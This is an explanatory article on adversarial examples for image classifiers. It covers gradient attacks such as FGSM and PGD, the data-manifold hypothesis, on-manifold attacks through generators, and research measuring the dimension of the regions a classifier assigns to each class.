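# Finding adversarial examples by moving along a learned manifold

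## Adversarial examples and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, although the correct answer has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025), a survey of such attacks, shows a picture of a robin that a standard image network labels correctly with 98.23% confidence. The same network misclassifies the picture after each pixel value is shifted by at most 4 parts in 255, too little for a person to notice. Researchers were already getting altered e-mails past spam filters in 2004, according to *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018). In 2013, Christian Szegedy and colleagues discovered that deep neural networks fail under surprisingly small changes to their inputs.

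The most common way to find an adversarial example is to adjust the pixels directly. Other methods move only along a surface of realistic images that a second network has learned, so that the result still looks realistic. The difference is easier to see if we treat each image as a point in a space.

### Images, classifiers and gradients

A computer stores a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, with a red, a green and a blue value for every pixel. After scaling each number to lie between 0 and 1, we can treat the image as a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, called the input space. Every possible image of that size is a point in this space, including those that look like television static.

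A classifier is a function that takes such a point and returns a probability for each class on a fixed list. Its prediction is the class with the highest probability. For CIFAR-10, a widely used dataset of small photographs, the list has ten classes, including cat, truck and frog.

The classifier's behavior depends on its parameters, θ. Training sets them using a loss, L(θ, x, y), which measures how badly the classifier does on image x with correct label y. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. It is near 0 when the classifier is confident and right, and large when it is confident and wrong. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter, and training repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

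Training differentiates the loss with respect to the parameters and adjusts them to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed, differentiate the loss with respect to the input, and adjust the pixels to raise the loss. The input gradient, ∇ₓL, has one entry per pixel value, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as that value increases.

### The two standard input-gradient attacks

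The attacker's changes to an input x must be limited, because replacing a cat with a truck would also change the classifier's output. The limit is usually a distance, and Serban and colleagues describe three in common use: L0 counts the altered values, L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and L∞ is the largest change to any single value. All the inputs within distance ε of x form a norm ball around x. For L∞, this ball is a cube with sides of length 2ε.

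On CIFAR-10 the usual L∞ radius is 8/255, so each of an image's 3,072 values may move up or down by as many as 8 of the 255 steps in an 8-bit image. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) define the task as finding a perturbation δ, no larger than ε, such that the most probable class for x + δ differs from the correct label. This condition does not require the altered image's true class to stay the same. The small radius has to ensure that, on the assumption that a change of 8 steps in brightness does not alter anyone's judgement of a picture.

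The simplest attack takes one step. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, called it the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The sign function discards the size of each gradient entry, so every pixel value moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. If the loss were exactly linear inside the cube, the resulting point would have the highest loss there.

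Why should such tiny changes matter? Take a single linear unit that multiplies n inputs by weights of average size m and adds up the products. Choosing the sign of each change to match the sign of its weight shifts the sum by ε · m · n. With 3,072 inputs and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 96 times the average weight, though no input has moved by more than about 0.03. Random noise of the same size does far less, because its contributions mostly cancel. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that real networks are close enough to linear for the same arithmetic to apply. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits in 28 by 28 greyscale pixels, their attack with ε = 0.25 made one network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. (That is a visible change, but people can still read the digits without trouble.)

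Networks are not exactly linear, however, and an attack that recomputes the gradient as it goes does better. This is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, established as the standard test:

x⁽ᵗ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵗ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x⁽ᵗ⁾, y)) )

Here α is a step size smaller than ε, and Π is the projection back into the allowed set. For an L∞ ball, Π clips each pixel value to within ε of its original. The search usually starts from a random point in the ball. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used a radius of 8 and steps of 2, on a pixel scale of 0 to 255. They also restarted the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the runs ended at very similar losses. They therefore conjectured that an attacker using only gradients will not do much better than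 PGD.

The same group used PGD for defence through adversarial training, which generates attacks during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. Their CIFAR-10 network labelled 87.3% of unaltered test images correctly, 56.1% after FGSM, 50.0% after seven steps of PGD and 45.8% after twenty. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier still labels correctly under the strongest attacks tried. As these results show, it is only an upper bound, because a better attack may lower it.

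Both formulas require ∇ₓL, so the attacker needs access to the classifier's parameters, which is called white-box access. An attacker with black-box access can only submit inputs and read the outputs, and often builds the adversarial example against a substitute model in the hope that it transfers to the target. Transferred examples are somewhat weaker. Seven-step PGD examples made on an independently trained copy of Mądry and colleagues' network left the original network's accuracy at 64.2%, compared with 50.0% for white-box examples. Examples from a copy with no adversarial training barely lowered its accuracy, leaving it at 86.0%.

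### The data manifold

For images, almost every point in the input space looks like static. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis* by imagining someone who draws pixel values at random and, for practical purposes, never gets a picture that a person would accept as natural. But natural images are not isolated points, because slightly deforming one gives another. The manifold hypothesis, which fits both observations, is that real data lie on or near a surface, or manifold, of far fewer dimensions than the input space. The dimension of the surface is the number of independent ways to move along it.

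When a digit 1, drawn as a vertical stroke 20 pixels tall and 3 wide, is gradually rotated, its image traces a curve through the 784-dimensional input space. Every point on the curve near the start is still a clear 1. After 30 degrees, roughly 42 white pixels have turned dark and as many dark ones have turned white, so the image has moved a straight-line distance of about 9. An L∞ attack of size 8/255 can move the same image by at most 0.88. The rotation leaves the digit a 1 but moves the image about ten times as far as the attack can, well outside the norm ball.

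Pixel distance is a poor measure of how far apart two images are along such a surface. Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Manitest*, point out that once a shifted object no longer overlaps with its original position, the pixel distance is the same whether the object moved slightly or a long way. They instead measured the length of the shortest path along the surface formed by the transformed images.

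The surface has more dimensions when the shape can do more than rotate. In *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, Koulakis and Seibold (2026) study a set of 64 by 64 pictures in which a simple shape can turn, grow or shrink, and slide horizontally or vertically. For each shape, the pictures form a four-dimensional surface in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Each point on the surface has four independent tangent directions. A step along a tangent direction stays on the surface to first order, which means that halving the step reduces its distance from the surface to about a quarter. The other 4,092 directions, called normal directions, are perpendicular to the surface, and a step along any of them leaves it immediately.

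Tangent and normal directions look different when drawn as images. *Representation Learning* reports that the tangent directions one network learned from handwritten digits resembled small translations and rotations, which are unlikely to change the class. A normal direction might be a faint speckle across the blank background, where shifting or rotating the digit would not put ink.

The controls that would generate real photographs are unknown, so researchers have to estimate the dimension from samples. In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated it from the distances between neighbouring images. They got 7 to 13 for MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10, and 26 to 43 for ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose images have 150,528 values each. They checked the method on artificial images with ten free controls, and the estimates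 settled around ten.

I would not lean on the exact figures.

 

Estimates of intrinsic dimension depend heavily on the method. *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) applies eight estimators to MNIST images of the digit 1 and gets values from about 8 to about 85. *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis* (2024) uses samples from a generative model and gets 66 to 120 across the ten digit classes. All of these figures are far below 784, the number of pixels in each image. A single smooth surface is also an idealisation. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (2022) presents evidence that common image collections form several disconnected pieces, mostly of differing dimension. *Representation Learning* (2012) allows data to lie near the surface rather than exactly on it, with the probability falling off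 sharply away from it.

### Generators and latent spaces

Nobody can write down an equation for the surface of cat photographs, but a generator can approximate it. A generator is a trained network g that maps a short list of numbers, the latent code z, to a realistic image g(z). The space of all codes is the latent space. As z varies, g(z) traces out a surface in the input space with at most as many dimensions as z. In an autoencoder, an encoder network compresses an image into a code, and the generator, called the decoder, rebuilds the image from it. Other models, such as GANs, normalizing flows and diffusion models, learn the mapping differently. A normalizing flow's code has as many numbers as the image has pixel values, so the flow can concentrate its images near a lower-dimensional surface but can't confine them to it.

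The term "latent space" can be confusing because it has more than one meaning. Guo and colleagues use it for the internal representations of deep networks in general, which would include the hidden layers of the classifier under attack. In a search along a learned manifold, the term refers to the generator's latent space.

### Adversarial examples that stay on the manifold

Once a search can travel along the surface, the norm ball no longer protects the true label. Keep deforming a handwritten 5 and it may turn into a real 6, at which point a classifier that answers "6" has made no mistake. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, therefore put the true label into the definition. For an image x with label y and a classifier f, an on-manifold adversarial example is an altered version x′ such that

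f(x′) ≠ y, but p(y | x′) > p(y′ | x′) for every other label y′.

The probabilities p come from the real distribution of data and labels, not the classifier's output. They are meaningful only where real data can occur, so x′ must lie on the manifold. An off-manifold adversarial example is usually a small step away from the manifold in a normal direction.

Nobody knows p for real images, so Stutz and colleagues trained a separate generator for each class, reasoning that a generator trained only on 5s will produce only 5s. This guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, and some of their generated letters were misshapen.

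Their paper also makes it easy to compare the two kinds of attack, because it writes both as the same problem:

- Input space: choose δ to maximise L(f(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.
- Latent space: choose ζ to maximise L(f(g(z + ζ)), y), with ‖ζ‖∞ ≤ η.

They solved both with the same gradient-based procedure. In the latent version, backpropagation continues through the generator to the code. An attack can therefore be both a "gradient attack" and a "manifold attack". Some latent-space attacks sample codes at random instead of using gradients, but many use gradients, and the main difference is the coordinates in which the search moves. The coordinates also determine what the limits mean. Stutz and colleagues set both ε and η to 0.3, but ε caps a change in brightness, while η caps a change in the code, which might thicken a stroke or remove the tail of an 8.

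### Two things called a learned manifold

A generator's surface is one thing that people may mean by a learned manifold. The other belongs to the classifier. Salvatore and colleagues define a network's perceptual manifold for a class c as the set of all inputs to which the network assigns that class with high confidence, normally above 0.9:

{ x : p(c | x) > 0.9 }

In this formula, p is the classifier's output. The formula doesn't involve a generator or require members of the set to look like anything recognizable, so a patch of static belongs to the perceptual manifold for "cat" if the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.95. For a standard CIFAR-10 network, the set has nearly as many dimensions as the input space.

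An image can lie on one manifold and not the other. Suppose PGD alters a photograph of a cat until the classifier labels it "truck" with 95% confidence. By definition, the altered image then lies on the perceptual manifold for trucks. Whether it still lies on the data manifold depends on the direction in which the search moved it.

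## The inputs a network assigns to each class

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), the first researchers to find adversarial examples in deep networks, described their search in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* as "a way to traverse the manifold represented by the network". The search changed pixels directly, without a generator or latent space, and the only network it needed was the classifier under attack, so the manifold must be the classifier's own.

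### The 2013 search

Szegedy and colleagues took an image x that a classifier f labelled correctly, chose a wrong label l, and looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce it:

minimise ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The second condition keeps all m pixel values valid. This search fixes the classification outcome and reduces the size of the perturbation needed to produce it, whereas FGSM and PGD try to maximize the loss for a perturbation of fixed size.

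The first condition is awkward, because f returns a label, and a label jumps from one class to the next with no slope to follow. They therefore replaced the condition with a penalty:

minimise c · ‖r‖ + L(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

L measures how far the classifier's output is from the wrong label l, so lowering L raises the classifier's confidence in l. The constant c sets the weight on the size of the perturbation.

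For each value of c, they solved this problem with box-constrained L-BFGS, where the "box" keeps every pixel value between 0 and 1. L-BFGS is an optimiser that uses its last few gradients to estimate how the function curves, which lets it choose better steps than plain gradient descent. An outer line search tries different values of c to find the highest one at which the label still changes. Above that value the perturbation is too small to change the label, and below it the perturbation is larger than it needs to be. (The paper has "minimum c", apparently a slip, since c multiplies the perturbation's size.) This procedure would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex, but neural networks have non-convex losses, so it finds a close point with the label l that may not be the closest.

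On MNIST, Szegedy and colleagues measured distortion as the root-mean-square change per pixel. One of their networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units, mislabelled 1.64% of the test digits. An average adversarial distortion of 0.058 reduced its accuracy on the training digits from 100% to 0%. Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, nearly twice as large, caused no errors on those digits, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on only 5%. With noise of 1, people can hardly read the digits, but the network in their illustration still labelled 51% correctly.

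Photographs needed even less distortion to be misclassified. For AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, the average distortion over 64 examples was 0.0065, or about 1.7 of the 255 brightness steps. The illustrations show randomly chosen photographs that AlexNet labels "ostrich" after the change.

The perturbations also caused errors in networks that weren't used to find them, though some of the published figures are weaker evidence of this than they look. A heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the examples made for the 100-unit network, but it also misclassified 21% of the unaltered training digits. A cleaner experiment split the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 digits. Networks A and B had different layer sizes and were trained on the first half. Network C had the same layer sizes as A but was trained on the second half. The table gives the share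 of altered test digits that each network misclassified.

| Change to the digits | Distortion | Network A | Network B | Network C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, made for A | 0.062 | 100% | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.06 | 2.2% | 2.6% | 2.4% |
| Adversarial, made for A, then stretched | 0.1 | 100% | 98% | 43% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 2.6% | 2.8% | 2.7% |

At their original size, the adversarial examples raised network C's error little more than noise did. Stretching them further in the same direction raised the error from 5.9% to 43%.

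### Pockets

Szegedy and colleagues offered a possible explanation for why a network can classify new test images well and still fail on inputs very close to them. Adversarial examples may form low-probability "pockets" in the manifold. These pockets would be so rare that a test set hardly ever contains one, yet "dense (much like the rational numbers)", so that one lies near virtually every test image. The researchers said that they didn't know how often such inputs occur.

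The comparison with the rational numbers can't be exact. There is a rational number between any two real numbers, but the rationals have total length zero, so a number drawn at random from an interval is almost surely irrational. Misclassified images, by contrast, take up some volume, because a network's output probabilities vary continuously with its input. If "truck" has the highest probability at one point, it also has the highest probability throughout some small ball around that point. For the same reason, a correctly labelled image has a small ball around it that contains no adversarial examples, so "dense" can only mean that there is an adversarial example a short distance away.

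Later accounts also place the pockets in a different manifold. *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2020) describes them as pockets in the data manifold, which would make them on-manifold adversarial examples. But the original wording refers to the network's manifold, and nothing in the 2013 search keeps an image on the data manifold.

Goodfellow and colleagues, including Szegedy, rejected the pockets explanation a year later. They argued that tiny pockets would not explain why separately trained networks have adversarial examples in the same places. On their linear account, misclassified inputs fill broad regions, because any large enough step that has a positive dot product with the loss gradient can cause an error. They moved a handwritten 4 forwards and backwards along the FGSM direction and recorded the scores of all ten classes. The scores changed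 nearly linearly, and the network assigned wrong labels over long stretches and the correct label only in a thin band around the original image.

When a deep network and a linear classifier both mislabelled an example made for the deep network, the linear classifier chose the same wrong class as the deep network 84.6% of the time. The stretched examples in the 2013 experiment also fit this account. If adversarial examples lay in small pockets, a longer step would be more likely to overshoot the pocket than to fool more networks.

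Balasubramanian, Sriramanan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Geometry of Blind Spots in Vision Models*, went further and actually travelled through a classifier's region for one class. Their method starts from a photograph of, say, a goose and heads for a photograph of a terrier. At each step it

- works out the direction from the current image to the terrier,
- removes the part of that direction that lies along the loss gradient, which is the part that would change the confidence in "goose" most,
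- moves a little way along what is left, and
- adds a small correction that raises the confidence again.

The gradient of the confidence points in only one direction, so in a space of D dimensions, moving in any of the D − 1 directions perpendicular to it leaves the confidence unchanged to first order.

The path ends at an image that people take for the terrier and the network labels "goose" with high confidence. The experiment covered about 1,000 ImageNet photographs with five targets each, using ResNet-50, a standard image network. The final images differed from their targets by a root-mean-square distance of 0.008, not much more than the distortion that Szegedy and colleagues needed for AlexNet. The average confidence along the straight line from each starting photograph to its endpoint was 0.96. The misclassified image next to the terrier therefore belongs to the same connected region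 of inputs labeled "goose" as an ordinary goose photograph.

Balasubramanian and colleagues got a different result with a standard targeted attack. They drew a straight line from each altered image to a real image of its new class. Over 1,000 pairs, the median confidence in that class fell almost to zero between the two ends. A curved path might still connect the two images. But the region for a class evidently isn't a simple blob around its photographs, and an attack can land in a part that no straight line within the region connects to those photographs.

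### Measuring the regions

Salvatore and colleagues tried to measure these regions, which they call perceptual manifolds, as a whole. To draw a sample from one, they start with an image whose pixel values are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. They then follow the gradient of the log class probability upward, clip the pixel values to the valid range after each step, and stop once the probability passes 0.9. The procedure resembles PGD, but it targets a chosen class and doesn't confine the image to a norm ball around the starting point.

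They collected about a million samples per class for their CIFAR-10 networks and estimated the dimension in two ways. One estimate is the participation ratio. It uses the eigenvalues λⱼ of the samples' covariance matrix, which are the variances along a set of perpendicular directions:

PR = (Σⱼ λⱼ)² / Σⱼ λⱼ²

If the samples vary equally in k directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is k. A direction with very little variance hardly affects the ratio.

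The two-nearest-neighbour (2NN) estimate of dimension divides each sample's distance to its second-nearest neighbour by its distance to the nearest. On a surface of d dimensions, the share of samples whose ratio is below μ should be 1 − μ⁻ᵈ. In many dimensions, the two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away, so the ratios cluster just above 1, and d is estimated from how tightly they cluster. The estimate is too low unless the number of samples grows exponentially with d, so the large values below are lower bounds.

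| Network and input | Input dimensions | PR, network's region | PR, photographs | 2NN, network's region | 2NN, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-28-10, CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | about 3,060 | about 10 | at least 500 | about 20 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 150,528 | over 130,000 | about 20 | – | – |
| CLIP, small images | 3,072 | about 2,650 | 10–11 | at least 412 | 21–23 |
| CLIP, full-size images | 150,528 | over 135,000 | about 20 | at least 3,450 | about 45 |

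The WideResNet is an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and has a robust accuracy of 0%. Salvatore and colleagues lowered the confidence threshold to 0.8 for ImageNet. CLIP has no fixed classes. It converts images and captions into vectors and scores their similarity, so they defined its region for a caption as all images with a cosine similarity of at least 0.6. This threshold is very demanding, since real photographs score about 0.3 against a vague caption such as "an image of a cat", and noise scores about 0.25. The region for a caption of random letters had the same dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom", and the samples from both looked like static.

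Salvatore and colleagues call the gap in dimension between the networks and the photographs exponential misalignment. They argue that volume typically grows exponentially with dimension, so there must be exponentially many inputs that a network confidently labels "cat" but a person would not. They also propose that this causes adversarial examples, because a region that fills most of the input space will be close to any image.

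To connect dimension with distance, they replace the region with a filled ellipsoid that has d dimensions and sits at a random place in the unit cube of D dimensions. The expected squared distance from a random point to its boundary is about

(D − d)/6 + max{0, √(d/6) − R}²

where R is the root-mean-square radius of the ellipsoid. The first term comes from the D − d directions in which the ellipsoid has no extent. Along each of them, the point and the ellipsoid's centre are two independent random numbers between 0 and 1, and their expected squared difference is 1/6. The second term is the distance that remains within the ellipsoid's own d directions, if the point lies beyond its edge. With radii between 6 and 30, the squared distance falls from about 500 for an ellipsoid of few dimensions to about 50 for one with all 3,072.

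The formula also shows that distance depends heavily on size. A ball with all 3,072 dimensions but a radius of 1 would be at a squared distance of about 468, only slightly nearer than a single point at 512. Salvatore and colleagues note that dimension alone doesn't determine distance. Even a squared distance of 50 is far for an attack, since moving every pixel value by the full 8/255 covers only 3. The model makes it plausible that larger regions of higher dimension are closer, but they are still too far away for an attack to reach.

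The stronger evidence comes from trained networks. Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 CIFAR-10 classifiers, most of them made robust by adversarial training. In networks with higher robust accuracy, the region of inputs assigned to a class had a lower dimension. For the most robust networks, the dimension averaged about 250 by participation ratio and about 150 by the 2NN estimate. The search from noise to the region covered a larger squared distance when the region's dimension was lower, rising from nearly zero for regions of the highest dimension to about 600 for those of the lowest.

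The samples also changed. One network with a robust accuracy of 43% had participation ratios from 1,397 for dogs to 3,016 for frogs, and all of its samples looked like noise. In another network, with a robust accuracy of 71%, the ratios for deer, dogs and horses were 80, 133 and 140, and some samples from these classes were recognisable as animals.

### What the dimension estimates depend on

Strictly speaking, each of these regions has the full dimension of the input space. Because the network's probabilities vary continuously, any input with a confidence above 0.9 is surrounded by a small ball of inputs whose confidence is also above 0.9, and this ball extends in all 3,072 dimensions. This is true of every network, however robust, and also of people. Someone who recognises a cat in a photograph will still recognise it after a little static has changed every pixel, so the set of images that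 people accept as cats also extends in all directions.

The figures of 3,060 and 250 are effective dimensions, which count only directions with a substantial share of the variance. Suppose photographs of cats varied in just ten directions, with a variance of 20 in each. Adding static with a standard deviation of 0.1 would spread them into all 3,072 dimensions but raise the participation ratio only from 10 to about 13. Effective dimensions are therefore sensible to compare. But an effective dimension describes a set of samples, so it depends on the sampling method.

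Here the starting point matters a great deal. Uniform noise varies equally in every direction and has the highest participation ratio possible. With a limited number of samples, the estimate falls a little short of that maximum, by an amount that Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, worked out. For pure noise, their approximation reduces to

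1/PR ≈ 1/(number of samples) + 1/(number of dimensions)

A million samples of pure noise would have a participation ratio of about 3,063 in CIFAR-10's input space and about 130,800 in ImageNet's. Salvatore and colleagues report about 3,060 and over 130,000 for the two standard networks, which is about what the noise would have given before the search began. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), a study of language models, shows the same effect, in which evenly spread noise pulls the participation ratio towards its maximum.

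The match occurs because a noise image needs only a slight change for a standard network to classify it as a cat, so each sample ends up very near the noise it started from. The appendices to Salvatore and colleagues' paper confirm this. For standard networks, the eigenvalues of the samples cluster around 0.1, close to the variance of a uniform random pixel value (1/12, or about 0.083). The samples also have the flat frequency spectrum of white noise.

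Another appendix repeats the search from natural photographs to compare distances. For the truck class, the distances from photographs were slightly shorter than those from noise, and the networks ranked in much the same order. Salvatore and colleagues did not estimate the dimension from these samples. For a standard network, the search would barely change the photographs, so the samples should have nearly the same covariance as the photographs, and a participation ratio nearer 10 than 3,000. The estimated dimension of the same region of the same network would then depend heavily on where the search began.

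The measurement still shows that almost any noise image has an input nearby that the network classifies as a cat with high confidence. But the trends in dimension and distance across the 18 networks are hardly independent, because both quantities measure how far the search has to go. In a robust network, the search has to travel further, so it overwrites more of the starting noise and the participation ratio falls.

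The fixed threshold may also exaggerate the trend. Robust networks are less confident, typically assigning 60% to 70% to CIFAR-10 images that they label correctly, while standard networks often assign 95% or more. A cut-off of 0.9 therefore excludes many ordinary photographs that a robust network gets right, leaving a more extreme set. The sampler also differed between networks, because the search succeeded on some of the robust ones only with added noise, momentum or a different optimiser.

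In an earlier study, *What does a deep neural network confidently perceive?*, Fort, Cubuk and colleagues (2022) started from a training photograph outside the target class instead of from noise. They chose d random directions from the photograph and searched only the flat slice spanned by those directions for an input that the network would assign to the target class. In three dimensions, a line and a plane generally meet, while two lines generally miss each other. By the same rule, a slice of d dimensions should meet a region once their dimensions add up to at least D, the dimension of the input space. The smallest d at which the search reliably succeeds therefore gives an estimate of the region's dimension, D − d. For a standard network on CIFAR-10, this estimate was above 3,000 for every class.

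So the high figures depend on how easy the region is to reach, not on starting from noise. A region that takes up one side of a flat boundary would score close to the maximum on this test, because a line in almost any direction eventually runs into it. Even a sensible linear classifier with two classes divides the input space into two such regions.

Fort and colleagues also found the opposite trend, in which networks with higher-dimensional regions were more robust to Gaussian noise and to a standard set of 15 image corruptions. More training data raised the dimension, and training on randomly shuffled labels lowered it. Salvatore and colleagues don't cite these results, although Fort and Ganguli worked on both papers. Both trends can be right, because random corruption isn't an attack and the two groups measured dimension differently, but a low dimension can't be a general sign of a robust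 network.

Balasubramanian and colleagues found that adversarial training had opposite effects on two networks' confidence near natural photographs. They took triangles with a photograph at one corner and two of their misclassified endpoints at the others, and averaged the confidence in the photograph's class over the whole triangle. Compared with ordinary training, adversarial training raised the average from 0.56 to 0.83 for ResNet-50 but lowered it from 0.68 to 0.59 for DeiT-S, a network of a different design.

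### Close to everything without being large

Szegedy and colleagues thought that adversarial examples lie in rare pockets, while Salvatore and colleagues conclude that each class region fills the input space. These views are partly compatible, because the pockets are rare among real photographs and the class regions are large among all possible inputs. Real photographs take up almost none of the input space, so a set can be enormous and still contain hardly any of them.

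But the regions are probably not enormous. A network can't assign two classes a probability above 0.9 for the same input, so the ten regions of a CIFAR-10 network don't overlap and can each fill at most a tenth of the space on average. This is true even if each region has an effective dimension of 3,060.

A test by Goodfellow and colleagues suggests that some of the regions a network assigns to classes are tiny, yet easy to reach from random images. They gave a CIFAR-10 network 1,000 images of Gaussian noise and counted a mistake whenever any class received a probability above 0.5. The network made a mistake on 93.4% of the images, with an average confidence of 84.4%. It labelled almost half of these misclassified images as frogs, and none as airplanes, cars, horses, ships or trucks. Then they moved noise images one gradient step towards a chosen class. This produced a confident classification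 as that class 75.3% of the time on average, ranging from 24.7% for airplanes to 100% for trucks.

Another network was trained, apparently on MNIST, to make no mistakes on Gaussian noise, but a single gradient step from the noise still fooled it. The training had removed the noise from the regions where the network was confident, but those regions were still nearby.

Classifiers are confident on adversarial examples partly because their probabilities have to add up to 1 and there is usually no class for "none of these". Li and colleagues trained two small MNIST networks, one with the usual output and one whose ten probabilities didn't have to add up to 1. The second was less confident on adversarial examples but no more accurate under strong attacks, so the lack of a "none of these" class helps explain the high confidence but not the errors.

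A simple calculation shows how a region can be tiny yet close to every input. Suppose half of the 3,072 pixel values in a small image, chosen at random, are given a plus sign and the rest a minus sign, and S is the sum of the signed values. For uniform noise, S has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of √(3,072/12) = 16. Suppose also that a classifier labels an image "truck" whenever S is above 80.

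Only about 3 noise images in 10 million are that far out, so the region for trucks has less than a millionth of the volume. But shifting every pixel value by 0.026 in the direction of its sign raises S by 80, and 0.026 is less than 7 of the 255 brightness steps. With the usual limit of 8 steps, an attacker could get more than four in five noise images classified as trucks. By contrast, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, almost four times as large, typically shifts S by less than 6.

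If Salvatore and colleagues' sampler started from noise and pushed each image just inside this region, the samples would still vary freely in every direction except one. A million of them would have a participation ratio of about 3,060, the same as a real network's, even though the region has almost no volume. A participation ratio near the maximum therefore doesn't show that a region is large.

The example reproduces most of what Szegedy and colleagues observed. Random sampling misses the region, a search that follows the gradient finds it almost at once, and it lies close to nearly every starting point. Unlike the pockets they described, it is one broad region with a flat boundary, as Goodfellow and colleagues argued. The regions in real networks are less tidy, as shown by the sharp drops in confidence that Balasubramanian and colleagues found between altered images and real members of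 the new class. Still, a region of this kind can lie close to every image without taking up much volume. The shortest way into it is to add a faint speckle across the whole picture, which no change of pose or lighting would produce.

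## Why input gradients point off the data manifold

Suppose the top left pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image. A linear classifier multiplies that pixel by a weight, but the product is always 0, so the weight doesn't affect the training loss and keeps its random initial value throughout training. The input gradient of a linear classifier is its list of weights, so it includes that random value. An attacker who follows the gradient may therefore brighten the corner, even though there is no evidence in the training data that the corner matters.

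The same can happen in any direction in which the training images don't vary. If the images lie near a surface of about twenty dimensions in a 3,072-dimensional space, that is nearly every direction. Training determines how the classifier behaves along the surface but does little to constrain its behaviour in directions perpendicular to it. Whether this matters depends on how strongly the classifier's output changes in those directions.

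### A theorem for flat data

Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, proved that it is, for a simple kind of network. It has d inputs and one hidden layer of m neurons:

N(x) = Σᵢ uᵢ · max(0, wᵢ · x)

Neuron i has a weight vector wᵢ and an output weight uᵢ. It is active when wᵢ · x is positive and outputs 0 otherwise. The sign of N(x) gives the predicted class. Each entry of wᵢ starts as a Gaussian random number with variance 1/d and is then trained by gradient descent. Each uᵢ is set at random to +1/√m or −1/√m and stays fixed. All the training data lie in a linear subspace P with d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ directions normal to P. The theorem makes no other assumption about the number or arrangement of the data points.

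The derivative of N with respect to wᵢ is uᵢx if the neuron is active and 0 if it isn't. Either way it is a multiple of x, which lies in P. Every update therefore moves wᵢ parallel to P, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P keeps its random initial value throughout training.

Now take a point x₀ in P at which k neurons are active. The input gradient there is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over those k neurons. Its normal part is a sum of k random vectors, each with ℓ entries of variance 1/(md), so its squared length is about kℓ/(md). Allowing a factor of two for bad luck gives the theorem:

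‖normal part of ∇ₓN(x₀)‖ ≥ √(kℓ / (2md))

This holds with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16) over the random initial weights.

In one experiment, Melamed and colleagues projected MNIST digits onto a 32-dimensional subspace, so d = 784 and ℓ = 752. If half the neurons are active, k/m is 0.5 and the bound is √(0.5 × 752 / (2 × 784)), or about 0.49. If the network stayed linear along the way, a step of length 6 normal to the subspace would reduce an output of 3, which corresponds to 95% confidence, to 0. By comparison, an image whose pixel values are all around 1 has a length of about 28.

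The theorem establishes that the gradient has a sizeable component normal to the subspace P, but not that the gradient points mostly off P. It doesn't limit the component within P, and training can make that component as large as the task requires.

A steep gradient also doesn't guarantee an adversarial example, because neurons switch on and off as the input moves. A second theorem deals with this. Write ŵᵢ for the part of wᵢ perpendicular to P, and consider the direction

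v = (sum of ŵᵢ over neurons with uᵢ < 0) − (sum of ŵᵢ over neurons with uᵢ > 0)

Random vectors in many dimensions are nearly perpendicular to one another, so each neuron responds to its own ŵᵢ in this sum much more than to all the others. A step along v therefore raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight and lowers the input of every neuron with a positive one. Far enough along v, a point that the network labelled positive becomes negative, and a step the other way flips a negative point. The direction is the same for every point in P. Only the distance varies, and it is at most

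8√2 · |N(x₀)| · (m/k′) · √(d/ℓ)

where k′ is the number of active neurons whose output weight has the opposite sign to the prediction.

The theorem's constants are too loose to give much information about a real network. The proof requires ℓ ≥ 32(m − 1) log(m²d), which Melamed and colleagues call a limitation of their technique. With d = 784 and ℓ = 752, this allows at most three neurons. If one of the three counts towards k′, the distance limit is about 35 times the network's output, which is longer than the image when the output is 1. The theorem is more informative about how the distance scales with d. If ℓ/d and k′/m stay fixed while d increases, the length of a typical image grows like √d, but the step needed to change its classification grows only with the network's output. For the points that are hardest for the network to classify, the output grows no faster than a power of log d,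 because the logistic loss is almost flat once a point is safely on the right side of the decision boundary.

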